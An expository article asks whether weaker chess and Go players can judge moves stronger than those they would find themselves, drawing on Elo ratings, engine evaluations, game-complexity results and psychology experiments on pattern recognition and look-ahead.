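# Judging moves and finding moves in chess and Go: can weaker players recognise stronger play?

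## The two abilities and the question

A player choosing a move in chess or Go must think of moves worth playing, which is called move generation, and judge how good they are, which is called move evaluation. Spectators of an ordinary game see only the resulting move, so it is hard to tell which ability produced it. The two abilities can be separated when a coach, a stronger opponent or a computer program shows a player a move they would never have thought of, and the player tries to judge it. How far that judgement can be trusted matters to anyone who learns from stronger players or takes their advice, and to arguments about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

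### The two games

Chess is played on a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds, and each kind moves differently. A player wins by checkmate, which *Article 1* of the World Chess Federation (FIDE) laws defines as an attack on the opponent's king that leaves the opponent without a legal move. The game is a draw if neither player can possibly give checkmate. It can also end in a draw in other ways, such as when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Draws are common between strong players.

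Go starts on an empty grid of 19 by 19 lines. The players take turns placing a stone on an intersection, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opposing stone, or a connected string of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. Under the scoring described by the British Go Association, players get one point for each vacant intersection inside their own territory and one for each stone they captured, and the higher total wins. Moving first is worth about 7 points, so White receives about that many in compensation, often 7½ in tournaments to avoid draws.

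A position is everything on the board at one moment, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has already moved. Neither game has dice or hidden cards, so every position has a true value, which is the result that would follow if both sides played perfectly from there on. Strictly, a move is a mistake only if it makes that result worse.

Nobody can work out the true value of most positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and a game length of about 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately. For Go it gives about 250 legal moves and a length of about 150. These figures imply roughly 10¹²³ possible lines of play in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Chess endings with up to seven pieces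 are the exception, because complete tables exist for them. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the tables' size at 140 terabytes. With more pieces on the board, a player's judgement is usually an estimate, and so is a program's.

### Finding a move and judging it

A club player with the white pieces in the middle of a chess game might have about 35 legal moves and consider only two. She could capture an undefended pawn with her queen, or she could castle, a special move that shelters the king behind its pawns. These two are her candidate moves.

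She then looks ahead, working out the replies and counter-replies that may follow. If the queen takes the pawn, Black's bishop can attack the queen. The queen retreats, and a black knight attacks her king and a rook at once. The king steps aside, the knight takes the rook, and she takes the knight. That line is seven plies long, a ply being one move by one side. She has won a pawn but given up a rook for a knight, a net loss of one point by the usual count (pawn 1, knight 3, rook 5). She sees no comparable loss after castling and thinks the position would be about level, so she castles.

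Suppose the best move was a quiet knight retreat that prepares an attack ten plies later. She didn't consider it, so she never judged it. If a coach points it out, she can look ahead from it as she did from the other two moves, and she may or may not see the attack. To judge the retreat, she has to find the follow-up moves and Black's defences.

Regan gives an example of the opposite gap, between knowing a verdict and finding the moves. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had computed a complete table for this ending. Players had always assumed that the rook must stay close to its king, but the table showed that it could often move away safely and hold out for as many as 31 of the 50 moves that the rules allow the attacker. Browne failed at the first attempt.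 After extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move. He knew from the start that the ending was a win, since that was the premise of the challenge. But a judgement can guide play only if it is fine enough to rank the available moves, and "winning" gave him little help because it was true of a great many of the positions he could steer towards.

### Ratings and ranks

The usual measure of playing strength is the rating system that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. If player *a* has the rating Ra and player *b* the rating Rb, then the expected score of *a* in one game is

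E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose that *a* is 200 points higher. The exponent is then −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player could reach that average with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, and a gap of 1,000 points gives 0.997.

FIDE's rating regulations (2023) use a table instead of the formula, and it gives the same expected score of 0.76 for the higher-rated player when the gap is 200 points. After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 20 for most established players rated below 2400. A player with that factor who beats someone rated 200 points higher had an expected score of 0.24, and so gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. Only differences between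 ratings in the same pool are meaningful. A chess website and FIDE rate separate pools, so an 1800 in one may be a good deal weaker than an 1800 in the other.

On FIDE's scale the bands run roughly as follows.

| Rating | Usual description |
|---|---|
| Below 1200 | Novice (FIDE publishes no ratings under 1400) |
| 1200–1600 | Casual or improving player |
| 1600–2000 | Club player |
| 2000–2200 | Expert |
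| 2200–2400 | Master |
| 2400–2500 | International Master |
| 2500–2600 | Grandmaster |
| Above 2600 | Strong grandmaster |

Some of the names in the upper half are official titles. FIDE awards Candidate Master, FIDE Master, International Master and Grandmaster, in rising order. Players also informally use "master" for anyone above 2200, and "strong grandmaster" is an informal term too. The highest rating Regan records is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014.

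Go players more often state their strength as a rank. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move to 1 dan and count up to about 7 dan, the top of the amateur scale. One rank corresponds to one handicap stone. If a 3-dan plays a 1-dan, the weaker player may place two stones before the game begins, which should make the chances about even. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan on the Go server KGS with about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps, and the whole scale generally covers no more than two or three handicap stones. National associations and servers also calibrate their ranks differently, so a rank such as 3 dan should be reported with the organisation or server where the player earned it.

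### Engine scores as a yardstick

An engine is a program that plays and analyses the game. A chess engine gives each position a score, traditionally in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). According to Regan, an engine typically counts a knight or bishop as 300 to 350 centipawns, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000, then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move. To score a move, the engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions where they end, and assumes that each side will choose its best move at every turn.

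The unit is still called a pawn, but it now has little to do with the value of the piece. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, set the scale by game results. A score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means a nearly certain draw. They refit the scale as the engine changes. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit on 109 million positions, after which an old score of about 0.78 becomes 1.00. Comparisons of centipawn figures from different years have to allow for these changes in scale.

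Other programs estimate the likely result of the game instead of giving a score in pawns. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, has predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019, according to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Earlier versions counted a draw as half a win, so their output was an expected score, the same quantity as E in the rating formula. Stockfish's evaluations can also be converted to expected scores. At 1.0, the engine wins half its games and draws nearly all the rest, so its expected score is about 0.75, roughly that of a player rated 200 points above the opponent. In Go, draws are so rare that the chance of winning is enough, and AlphaGo estimated that chance.

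Chess engines now play so much better than humans that their scores are used to judge human moves. Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a human would first have to score a few draws and wins against it. The usual method is to compare the engine's score for its preferred move with its score for the move the human played. If the engine prefers a knight retreat and scores it 0.60 pawns higher than castling, a player who castles loses 60 centipawns. Chess websites turn these losses into labels like "blunder", which the engine itself does not produce.

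There is also direct evidence that the scores predict results in human games. Regan took games between players of nearly equal rating, had Stockfish 7 score the positions, and plotted the scores against the points the players went on to earn. For players rated in the 2600s and in the 1600s, the results lay almost exactly on S-shaped curves of the same family as the rating formula. The curve was about 60% steeper for the stronger group, so an advantage of a given size brought them more points. Regan suggests that skill is therefore largely a matter of how sharply a player perceives value. That may be right, but the curves cannot establish it, because they would look much the same if weaker players saw their advantage perfectly well but failed to find the moves that turn it into a win.

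An engine's score is still an estimate. Regan discusses a position that the seven-piece tables show to be a draw, although engines may put White one to two pawns ahead on material. In one line from that position, the score can change with the amount of memory the program has. Engines also score moves on the assumption that the opponent is strong, so a move that loses 30 centipawns but sets problems no club player can solve may be the better choice in a club game.

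### Three meanings of recognising stronger play

When people say that a weaker player can, or cannot, recognise stronger play, they may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that the player can see that a given move is strong. Somebody shows the club player the knight retreat, without telling her who suggested it or how the game went, and asks whether it is better than castling. An engine can then check her answer. This is the simplest form of move evaluation, but it is hard to test, because showing her a surprising move hints that it is strong.

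Or they may mean that she can tell which of two players, or two advisers, is stronger. If she can see their results, she doesn't need to understand the moves. If one Go player wins 76% of games against another, the better player will win a best-of-five match about 91% of the time, so a spectator who doesn't know the rules can usually identify the stronger player from the match result. Without results, she has to infer strength from the moves or from the explanations that come with them. Her own judgement of moves then matters again, though some of her errors may cancel out over a long series.

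People also say that a player recognises a strong move when she accepts it as strong after learning the outcome of the game, an engine's score or the reputation of whoever played it. She may learn a good deal by then working out why the move is strong, but her acceptance is not evidence that she would have picked it out beforehand.

One kind of evidence seldom settles all three. An experiment in which players assess unfamiliar moves without seeing an engine's verdict tests whether they can recognise a strong move. Professionals' praise for a computer's move is much stronger evidence if they gave it during the game than if they gave it after the computer had won. Records of past games can show whether the quality of the moves reveals which player is stronger. A weaker player's choice between two advisers' proposals is harder to classify, because she may pick the better move on its merits or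 may have worked out which adviser to trust.

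## What theory says: each ability can be turned into the other

Anyone who could judge every chess or Go position correctly would also know what to play. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could choose moves this way. Suppose the machine has an exact rule that gives +1 for a position its side can win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. On its turn, it applies the rule to the position after each legal move and plays a move with the highest value. It would never throw away a win or a draw.

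Nim has a rule of this kind. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The rule uses the pile sizes written in binary, one above the other. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win. The rule doesn't give the winning move directly, but the player can find it by checking the twelve possible moves. Only taking two matches from the pile of three leaves every column even.

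The same procedure requires judging about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go. A judge who needed one second per position would take about half a minute to choose a chess move and four minutes to choose a Go move.

The judge does have to consider everything relevant. Walter Browne's verdict that queen against rook was a win did not account for how many of his 50 moves remained. Shannon treats the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move as part of the position. A judge who kept that count would see when a move left too few to win, making the position a draw, and could avoid that move.

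The conversion also works in reverse. A player who always finds a best move can judge a position by playing it out against herself, choosing a best move for each side until the game ends. The result is the position's true value. To judge a single move, she makes it and plays on from there. Either way, she has to find a move for every turn left in the game.

The method is much less reliable with players who make mistakes. If a player goes wrong on 1% of plies, only 45% of her 80-ply games will be free of error. She can average the results of many games, but the average estimates how players of her own strength would score from the position, which may differ from its true value. To tell apart two Go moves that give 53% and 50% chances of winning, she needs about 2,200 games from each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A program can play that many, though modern programs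 also have a value network that estimates the chance of winning directly and a policy network that proposes moves.

In practice, people mix the two abilities. Shannon pointed out that counting pieces is meaningless halfway through an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen is nine points ahead only until the opponent recaptures. So a player looks ahead until the position is quiet and then estimates who is better. If she misses a good move for either side while looking ahead, her judgement suffers too.

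### What follows for a weaker judge

Suppose a club player rated 1600 could grade any chess move as accurately as a grandmaster, in five seconds. She could then grade the 35 or so legal moves in a typical position in about three minutes, a normal pace for a slow tournament game. By playing the move she graded highest, she would play like a grandmaster. Since players rated 1600 don't play that well, they can't grade moves that accurately in five seconds.

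This argument applies only to a judge who is fast and accurate on every legal move, including absurd ones. A player who grades 34 moves correctly but badly overrates the 35th will play the 35th. Someone who only has to compare a few sensible moves has an easier task, and may be much better at it than at playing.

A small calculation shows how much a short list helps. Suppose the player's estimate of each move is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, the errors are independent, and one move is truly better than the others by 0.5s. If there are two candidate moves, the difference between her two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.41s, and she picks the better move 64% of the time. Researchers on perception meet the same problem when a subject has to say which of M stimuli contained a faint signal. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal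 signals*, give the chance of a correct choice as

P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where d is the true advantage in units of s (here 0.5), φ is the normal bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that the estimate of one inferior move falls below x. The integral covers every estimate x that the best move might receive, and all M − 1 others have to fall below it. With 30 candidates, of which 29 are equal, P is about 8.4%. Blind guessing would give 3.3%. The printed values in Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, fit this: about 10% for 24 alternatives and 8% for 32.

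The player does so badly with 30 moves because she will probably rate at least one of the 29 ordinary ones too highly. To be right 64% of the time, she would need a true gap of about 2.4s, so her errors would have to be nearly five times smaller. Achieving that by averaging would take more than 20 independent assessments of each move.

More time helps her only if her errors change from one look to the next. If she undervalues quiet retreats every time, looking again won't correct the mistake. But if two moves lead to similar positions that she misjudges in the same way, the mistake cancels when she compares them. If her errors on the two moves have a correlation of 0.75, her chance of picking the better one rises from 64% to 76%.

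A short list also leaves more time for each move. A player with ten minutes has about 17 seconds for each of 35 moves, but five minutes each if the list has only two. If she needs an hour of analysis to judge a move well, she would need 35 hours to check all 35, so she could be a good judge at home and still play poorly in tournaments.

A player who chooses from a list of moves also depends on whoever drew it up. If a grandmaster proposes two good moves, a club player will play a good one even if she tosses a coin, so her results will make her judgement look better than it is. This makes it harder to assess a human's judgement in any game where they choose among an engine's proposals.

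Sometimes she doesn't need to judge, because the endgame tables already give the result. The result of a finished game is much weaker evidence about any one move, since it also depends on everything else the two players did.

### What a proof of a move looks like

A weaker player can also rely on a proof, if one is short enough to check. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes the proof of a win as a finite tree of moves. The tree needs only one move wherever the winner is to play, but it must include every legal reply by the opponent. Each branch must end in a position that is clearly won.

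In a forced checkmate in n moves, the attacker makes n moves and the defender makes n − 1 replies in between. If the defender can choose from b replies each time, a proof that the mate is forced contains b^(n−1) lines. With 30 possible replies, the proof of a mate in three has 900 lines. Finding the mate by brute force is far harder, because the searcher must also try about 30 moves for the attacker at each of three turns. That makes 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines.

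Checks shorten the proof because a defender in check often has only a few legal replies. With five replies each time, a mate in five needs only 625 lines. In practice the work is smaller still, because the same mating move may answer nearly all the defences, and the player can deal with those together.

The refutation of a bad move is also a proof, in this case that the opponent wins. If castling allows a forced mate in two, a coach can show the club player the reply and let her try every escape. She may never have found the reply herself, but she can be quite sure that castling loses. She does need to see the answer to each escape, or be able to work it out, because the first move alone leaves most of the original problem unsolved.

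No short proof of this kind exists for the quiet knight retreat that prepares an attack ten plies later. The coach claims that the retreat is better than 34 other moves, most of which don't lose by force either. A strict proof would have to establish the retreat's result against every defence and show that each of the other moves gives a worse one. If the position is a draw with best play, many of the moves probably keep the draw, so strictly there is no single best move. The coach means that the retreat gives better practical chances, which a few sample lines can illustrate but not prove.

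Exact verdicts take a lot of computation even on tiny Go boards. To show that Black wins by v points with best play, Kharma and Schintke prove both that Black wins if White receives v − ½ points in compensation and that White wins if given v + ½. One proof is enough only when the win covers the whole board. Their program solves the 5×5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, while the previous best program needed 5.25 hours with six processes. Their results extend to boards of 30 intersections, compared with 361 on the ordinary board.

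A proof can also fail at a single move. In an earlier solution, Black wins all 28 points of the 4×7 board under a rule that bans only the immediate repetition of a position. Kharma and Schintke used the stricter rule that no whole-board position may recur, and found that Black wins by only 12. They also identified the move at which the published best line fails under that rule. A person checking that line for plausibility would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

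### Boards of any size

Computer scientists have asked whether there might be a quick way to judge positions, like the binary rule for nim. A huge number of possible moves doesn't rule this out. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim games of moderate size have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy.

To study the question mathematically, researchers ask how the work of deciding who wins grows with the size of the board. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) collects the known results and adds a new one. In the table, "complete" for a class means the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

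| Game on a board of any size | Rule about long games | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | No limit | Complete for exponential time |
| Chess | Draw after a set number of moves without progress, growing moderately with the board | Complete for polynomial space |
| Chess | No position may recur | Complete for exponential space |
| Go | Japanese rules | Complete for exponential time |
| Go | Chinese rules: no position may recur | Complete for exponential space if a compact description of the earlier positions comes with the board; otherwise open |

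For the games that are complete for exponential time or space, no method can decide every position in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. Most researchers believe the same is true of games that are complete for polynomial space, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only as such a power, but nobody has proved it.

The proofs encode other problems as game positions. *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980) shows how to turn a logical formula into a Go position. A huge white group is almost surrounded and can escape only through a gap into a network of channels. The players' choices at the forks represent setting parts of the formula to true or false, and Black can capture the group exactly when the whole formula is true. Anyone who could quickly judge all such positions could quickly solve every problem in the polynomial-space class.

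These results apply to choosing moves as well as to judging positions. A player who could judge any position quickly and perfectly could also find a perfect move quickly by judging the position after each legal move, because the number of legal moves grows only moderately with the size of the board. Playing a position out is a quick way to judge it only if games are reasonably short, and without a limit on length, games on large boards can last for exponentially many moves.

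None of this settles how hard the ordinary games are. Lichtenstein and Sipser note that 19×19 Go is finite, so a large table could in principle contain a winning strategy, and that their result has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. The hard positions may also look nothing like those in real games. Bläser and Czerner quote a passage from the original proof for chess saying it is doubtful that players could easily reach its positions from any reasonable start.

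Even so, mathematicians disagree on how much the results suggest about ordinary chess. In *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a mailing-list exchange, a contributor named Chow took the exponential-time result as initial evidence that a hard core of chess tactics will always resist simple analysis. The respondent called the connection with ordinary 8×8 chess "extremely remote". The second view seems more accurate for human judges, who need only estimates good enough to choose between a few moves, not exact verdicts on every position.

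### How much one move reveals

Even a good judge may learn little about two players from one move each. An informal estimate of how little starts from the chess rating scale, which runs from about 800 for a weak player to 3500 for a top engine. A gap of 300 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 0.85, which is enough to tell the two apart fairly well. The scale therefore holds about ten levels spaced 300 points apart.

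If a game is treated as 30 separate contests, one for each decision, all equally important and with independent luck, the stronger player's advantage grows 30-fold over the game, while the luck grows only by a factor of the square root of 30, about 5.5. A single decision therefore separates players 5.5 times less sharply than a whole game, and the ten levels shrink to 1.8. For two players 300 points apart, the gap on one decision is worth about 55 points. The stronger player comes out ahead on only 58% of decisions, so even a spectator with perfect judgement would often prefer the weaker player's move.

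The figure of ten levels is rough. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a discussion of how to count levels of skill, includes the objection that winning percentages are a poor basis for counting them. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, a 300-point rating gap would shrink to about 127 points, although the players would be as skilled as before.

The assumption that all decisions matter equally is more doubtful. Perhaps most moves make no difference and rare blunders decide games. If only two of the 30 decisions mattered, the stronger of the same two players would do better on each of those two about 77% of the time, and there would be no difference between the players on the other 28.

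There is good evidence that the stakes vary greatly from move to move. In *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023), the physicist Marc Barthelemy had Stockfish score the best and second-best moves throughout about 100 rapid and blitz games and 100 engine games. He left out exchanges of pieces, where the best move is usually obvious. The gap between the two scores followed a power law, with the chance of a gap of size Δ falling roughly as 1/Δ^1.84. Small gaps are therefore very common, but huge ones occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. Barthelemy calls the positions with large gaps "tipping points" and concludes that they largely determine the result.

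Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, studied 7,000 games at three levels, from online players rated below 1500 to world and European championships. In one example position, the three best moves score 0.37, 0.37 and 0.35 pawns, so the choice among them hardly matters. In another, the best move wins the queen and scores 2.96, while the next best scores −4.11. After the opening in the championship games, the eventual winners found the best move more than 90% of the time when the gap in score between it and the alternatives was above average, and the losers found it less often.

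That fits the blunder explanation, but the winners also chose the best move more often when Chacoma and Billoni counted all positions, so the quieter decisions may matter too. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes how Tamal Biswas, working on a statistical model of chess decisions, could distinguish skill levels using only the cases where players made mistakes. Mistakes evidently carry a lot of information about strength, though good moves may carry some too.

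Large gaps are easier for a weaker judge to see. Chacoma and Billoni found that players at both ends of their range, championship players and those rated below 1500, chose the best move more often as the gap grew. The noisy-judge calculation gives the same pattern. Barthelemy puts a typical gap at around 10 centipawns. A player whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100 centipawns would pick the better of two such moves 53% of the time. With a gap of 77 centipawns, she would be right 71% of the time.

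Barthelemy found a gap of exactly that size on White's 13th move in the second game of the 2023 world championship match. Stockfish scored the best move at +19 centipawns and the second-best at −58. Ding Liren, playing White, instead pushed his king's pawn, which scored −65, and lost 16 moves later.

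## Experiments on how strong moves come to mind

Chess players usually think seriously about only three or four of the legal moves in a position. Psychologists' leading explanation of how players find these moves is the recognition account, which holds that experts remember a great many patterns of pieces from past games and study, and that a familiar pattern brings good moves to mind.

### Thinking aloud

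The account goes back to Adriaan de Groot, who was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player when he began his experiments in 1938. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the English version of his 1946 dissertation, describes the method. De Groot showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked him to choose a move as he would in a tournament, saying everything he thought aloud. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

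De Groot compared five grandmasters with five players of expert strength on the same position. The grandmasters chose better moves, as he had expected. But their thinking looked much like the experts' to an observer, though he had also expected them to look further ahead.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Candidate moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
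| Longest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned at any depth | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, while all five experts missed the win. De Groot concluded that a grandmaster sees almost at once what a position is about and in which direction to search, while an expert finds this out slowly or not at all. He added that the grandmaster also evaluates positions more accurately.

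The first of these advantages is in generating moves and the second is in evaluating them, but the counts in the table can't be used to separate the two. An expert who never thought of the winning move could have the same counts as one who thought of it and rejected it. Ten players and one position are also too few to establish that depth doesn't matter. Later researchers found that stronger players tend to look somewhat further ahead, though they still examine a tiny fraction of the possible lines.

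### Remembering a position after a few seconds

If masters play better because they recognise what a position is about, their advantage should show up within seconds. In 1944 de Groot tested this with four players, each from a different level. Euwe was the grandmaster and de Groot himself the master. Each player saw a position for a few seconds, usually between two and ten, took about half a minute to collect his thoughts, and then reconstructed it from memory. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the expert 68% and the weakest player 51%.

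In one of these positions, White had a fierce attack, but Black was two minor pieces (knights or bishops) ahead. After viewing it for five seconds, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly. He also suggested capturing a knight with a rook and said he now believed Black was winning, though he wouldn't have dared to say so a minute earlier. De Groot first thought White's attack was deadly, but after counting the pieces from memory he also favoured Black. The expert remembered the material as equal and preferred White. The brief view had given Euwe a candidate move and the basis for a verdict. The expert misjudged the position partly because he had taken in less of the board.

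De Groot tested only one player at each level, including himself. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player (Class A) and a beginner. After seeing middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds each, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4.

Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces at random over the board. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master evidently remembered real positions well because they contained arrangements he knew, not because he had a better memory in general.

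Chase and Simon called these familiar arrangements chunks. Short-term memory seems to hold only about five items, so a master who recalls more than 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. They filmed players rebuilding positions to identify these groups. When players could look back at the original, they usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, and paused longer when they had to look again. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more during recall as a boundary between chunks.

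The usual estimate is that a master stores about 50,000 chunks, and computer simulations of players' recall support that figure. A player who learned that many in ten years would have learned about 14 a day. Players recall a position less well if it is a mirror image of a real one, which suggests that a chunk records particular pieces on particular squares.

The result with random positions has not held up entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected the experiments that had used truly random positions and short viewing times, and found that stronger players remembered the positions somewhat better in all of them except Chase and Simon's. A small advantage is compatible with the recognition account, since a few familiar groups of pieces will appear on a random board by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

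### From a pattern to a move

None of these memory tests required anyone to choose a move. To explain skill at playing, the recognition account must also connect recognising patterns to choosing moves. *Expert Chess Memory* states that players associate chunks with possible moves, and that this generally lets masters choose good moves with only moderate look-ahead.

A standard attack on a castled king shows how this could work. Black's king stands behind its row of pawns with no black knight guarding it, and White has a bishop aimed at the pawn beside the king and a knight ready to jump forward. An experienced player who sees this arrangement thinks at once of taking the pawn with the bishop, although the bishop is worth three times as much. She imagines the king recapturing, recognises the new arrangement, and thinks of a knight check. After the check she recognises a third arrangement and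 thinks of bringing in the queen. She still has to look ahead, because the attack may fail if Black has a bishop that can drop back to defend. But she doesn't have to sort through all the legal moves, and she may not notice most of them.

Small groups of pieces, or chunks, seem too local to explain how players grasp a whole position, so Fernand Gobet, a psychologist and chess player, and Herbert Simon extended the account with template theory. In this theory, chunks grow into templates when a player meets them often. Templates are larger structures with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) puts the time needed to fill in these details at about a quarter of a second. A template for a common type of position can also hold plans and typical tactics. According to Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert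 problem solving*, templates let a player think from one type of position to another as well as move by move.

Gobet turned the theory into a computer model, SEARCH. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* gives the model's predictions for a player with 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster. In the model's look-ahead, 62% of the moves come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These proportions come from the model, and nobody has measured them in a human player.

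In Gobet's theory, patterns also supply evaluations, which let a player stop looking ahead sooner. A weaker player who lacks the relevant pattern therefore lacks both a prompt to consider a strong move and a quick way to tell that it is good when she is shown it. She can still look ahead, which may be enough to judge the bishop sacrifice, with its checks, but not a quiet knight retreat whose merit a grandmaster knows from hundreds of similar games.

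### Choosing moves in random positions

If skill depends on familiar patterns, it should shrink in positions that have few of them. Holding and Reynolds tested this in *Recall or evaluation of chess positions as determinants of chess skill* (1982). They briefly showed randomly arranged positions to players of different strengths, asked them to recall the pieces, and then gave them time to choose a move.

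The stronger players chose better moves than the weaker ones but remembered the positions no better, so memory for what they had just seen doesn't explain their advantage.

Holding and Reynolds also asked the players to evaluate the positions, and the evaluations didn't correlate with rating. On some positions, though, the stronger players' evaluations became more accurate after they had analysed, which suggests that looking ahead improved their judgement. This result is weaker than the one for moves because it appeared only on some positions.

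One problem is that Holding and Reynolds scored the moves themselves. In 1982 they had no engine strong enough to do it, and random positions are hard to judge. Scoring errors would usually weaken a correlation, unless the scorers tended to favour the kind of move that strong players like. The positions may also have contained patterns. Gobet and Simon called them "semi-random" and cite a 1987 experiment by Lories in which stronger players remembered these same positions better than weaker players did when given a full minute to look. A player choosing a move also has more than a brief look, and may find familiar groups of pieces that the recall test missed.

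Dennis Holding thought that skill rests mainly on search, general knowledge and evaluation. Gobet and Simon (1998) replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that recognition guides the search itself. Gobet later stressed that Chase and Simon had always assumed that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine. A random position may be unfamiliar to a player but lead, two plies later, to a familiar pattern such as a knight fork.

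That reply is fair, but it makes the recognition account harder to refute. If recognition can operate at any point in a line of play, it can be credited with almost any good move that a strong player finds by looking ahead. The experiment does refute the simpler idea that a master recognises the move from the position in a few seconds and looks ahead only to confirm it.

### Taking away time to look ahead

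Another way to compare how much recognition and look-ahead contribute is to limit thinking time. Recognition takes a second or two, while look-ahead takes minutes, so if a master still plays well at high speed, recognition must account for much of the master's strength.

Gobet and Simon applied this reasoning to Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in *The roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search in time-constrained expert problem solving* (1996). Kasparov had played matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong opponents at once. If each opponent took three minutes a move, he had about 22 to 45 seconds for each of his own. Gobet and Simon computed the rating that matched his results and judged that he had lost little strength, which they took as evidence that recognition predominates.

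Lassiter (2000) disputed their conclusion in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*. Gobet and Simon's reply added four more matches. With these included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, and the middle half of the results spanned 203.5 points. Even with 16 matches, a spread that wide would give the median a standard error of nearly 50 points.

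Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put Kasparov's loss at 100 rating points and objected to calling it slight, since it would have dropped him from first in the world to about tenth. Under the rating formula, a player who loses 100 points has an expected score of 0.36 against a former equal, down from 0.50. But Kasparov was still playing at grandmaster strength with a fraction of the usual time. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't settle the dispute without predicting how large the loss should be if players find moves mainly by recognition. He also had enough time in each game to look several plies ahead, so even a loss of zero wouldn't have shown that he was relying on recognition alone.

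Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, directly measured the effect of speed on moves by comparing the same grandmasters in classical games, at about three minutes a move, and in rapid games, at under 30 seconds. They generally counted a move as a blunder if a computer rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's own choice. The blunder rate was 5.02 per thousand moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games, a difference Chabris and Hearst called substantial. Gobet replied that a sixfold cut in thinking time had increased the number of blunders by only 36.5%, and that the additional blunders amounted to less than 0.2% of all moves.

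The second of Gobet's percentages makes the effect look smaller than it is. Grandmasters hardly ever blunder, so any change will be tiny as a share of all their moves, but a single blunder can decide a game. Over 40 moves, the rates work out at 0.20 blunders per player in a classical game and 0.27 in a rapid one. Gobet's stronger objection is that the count includes only gross mistakes, while top players may lose more games through a build-up of small ones.

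In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds a move. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, argued that if fast processes explain much of the difference in skill between players, blitz results should closely follow ordinary ratings. They did in tournament records, where blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of about .9. innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* reports that the match was closer among stronger players, and interprets this as a sign that masters use the same quick intuition in both kinds of chess.

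But a high correlation is weak evidence about how well anyone plays at speed. If every player lost 300 rating points in blitz, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The inference also assumes that 7.5 seconds leaves almost no time for look-ahead. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this and reports that stronger players calculate more accurately. The best blitz players could therefore be the best at calculating quickly.

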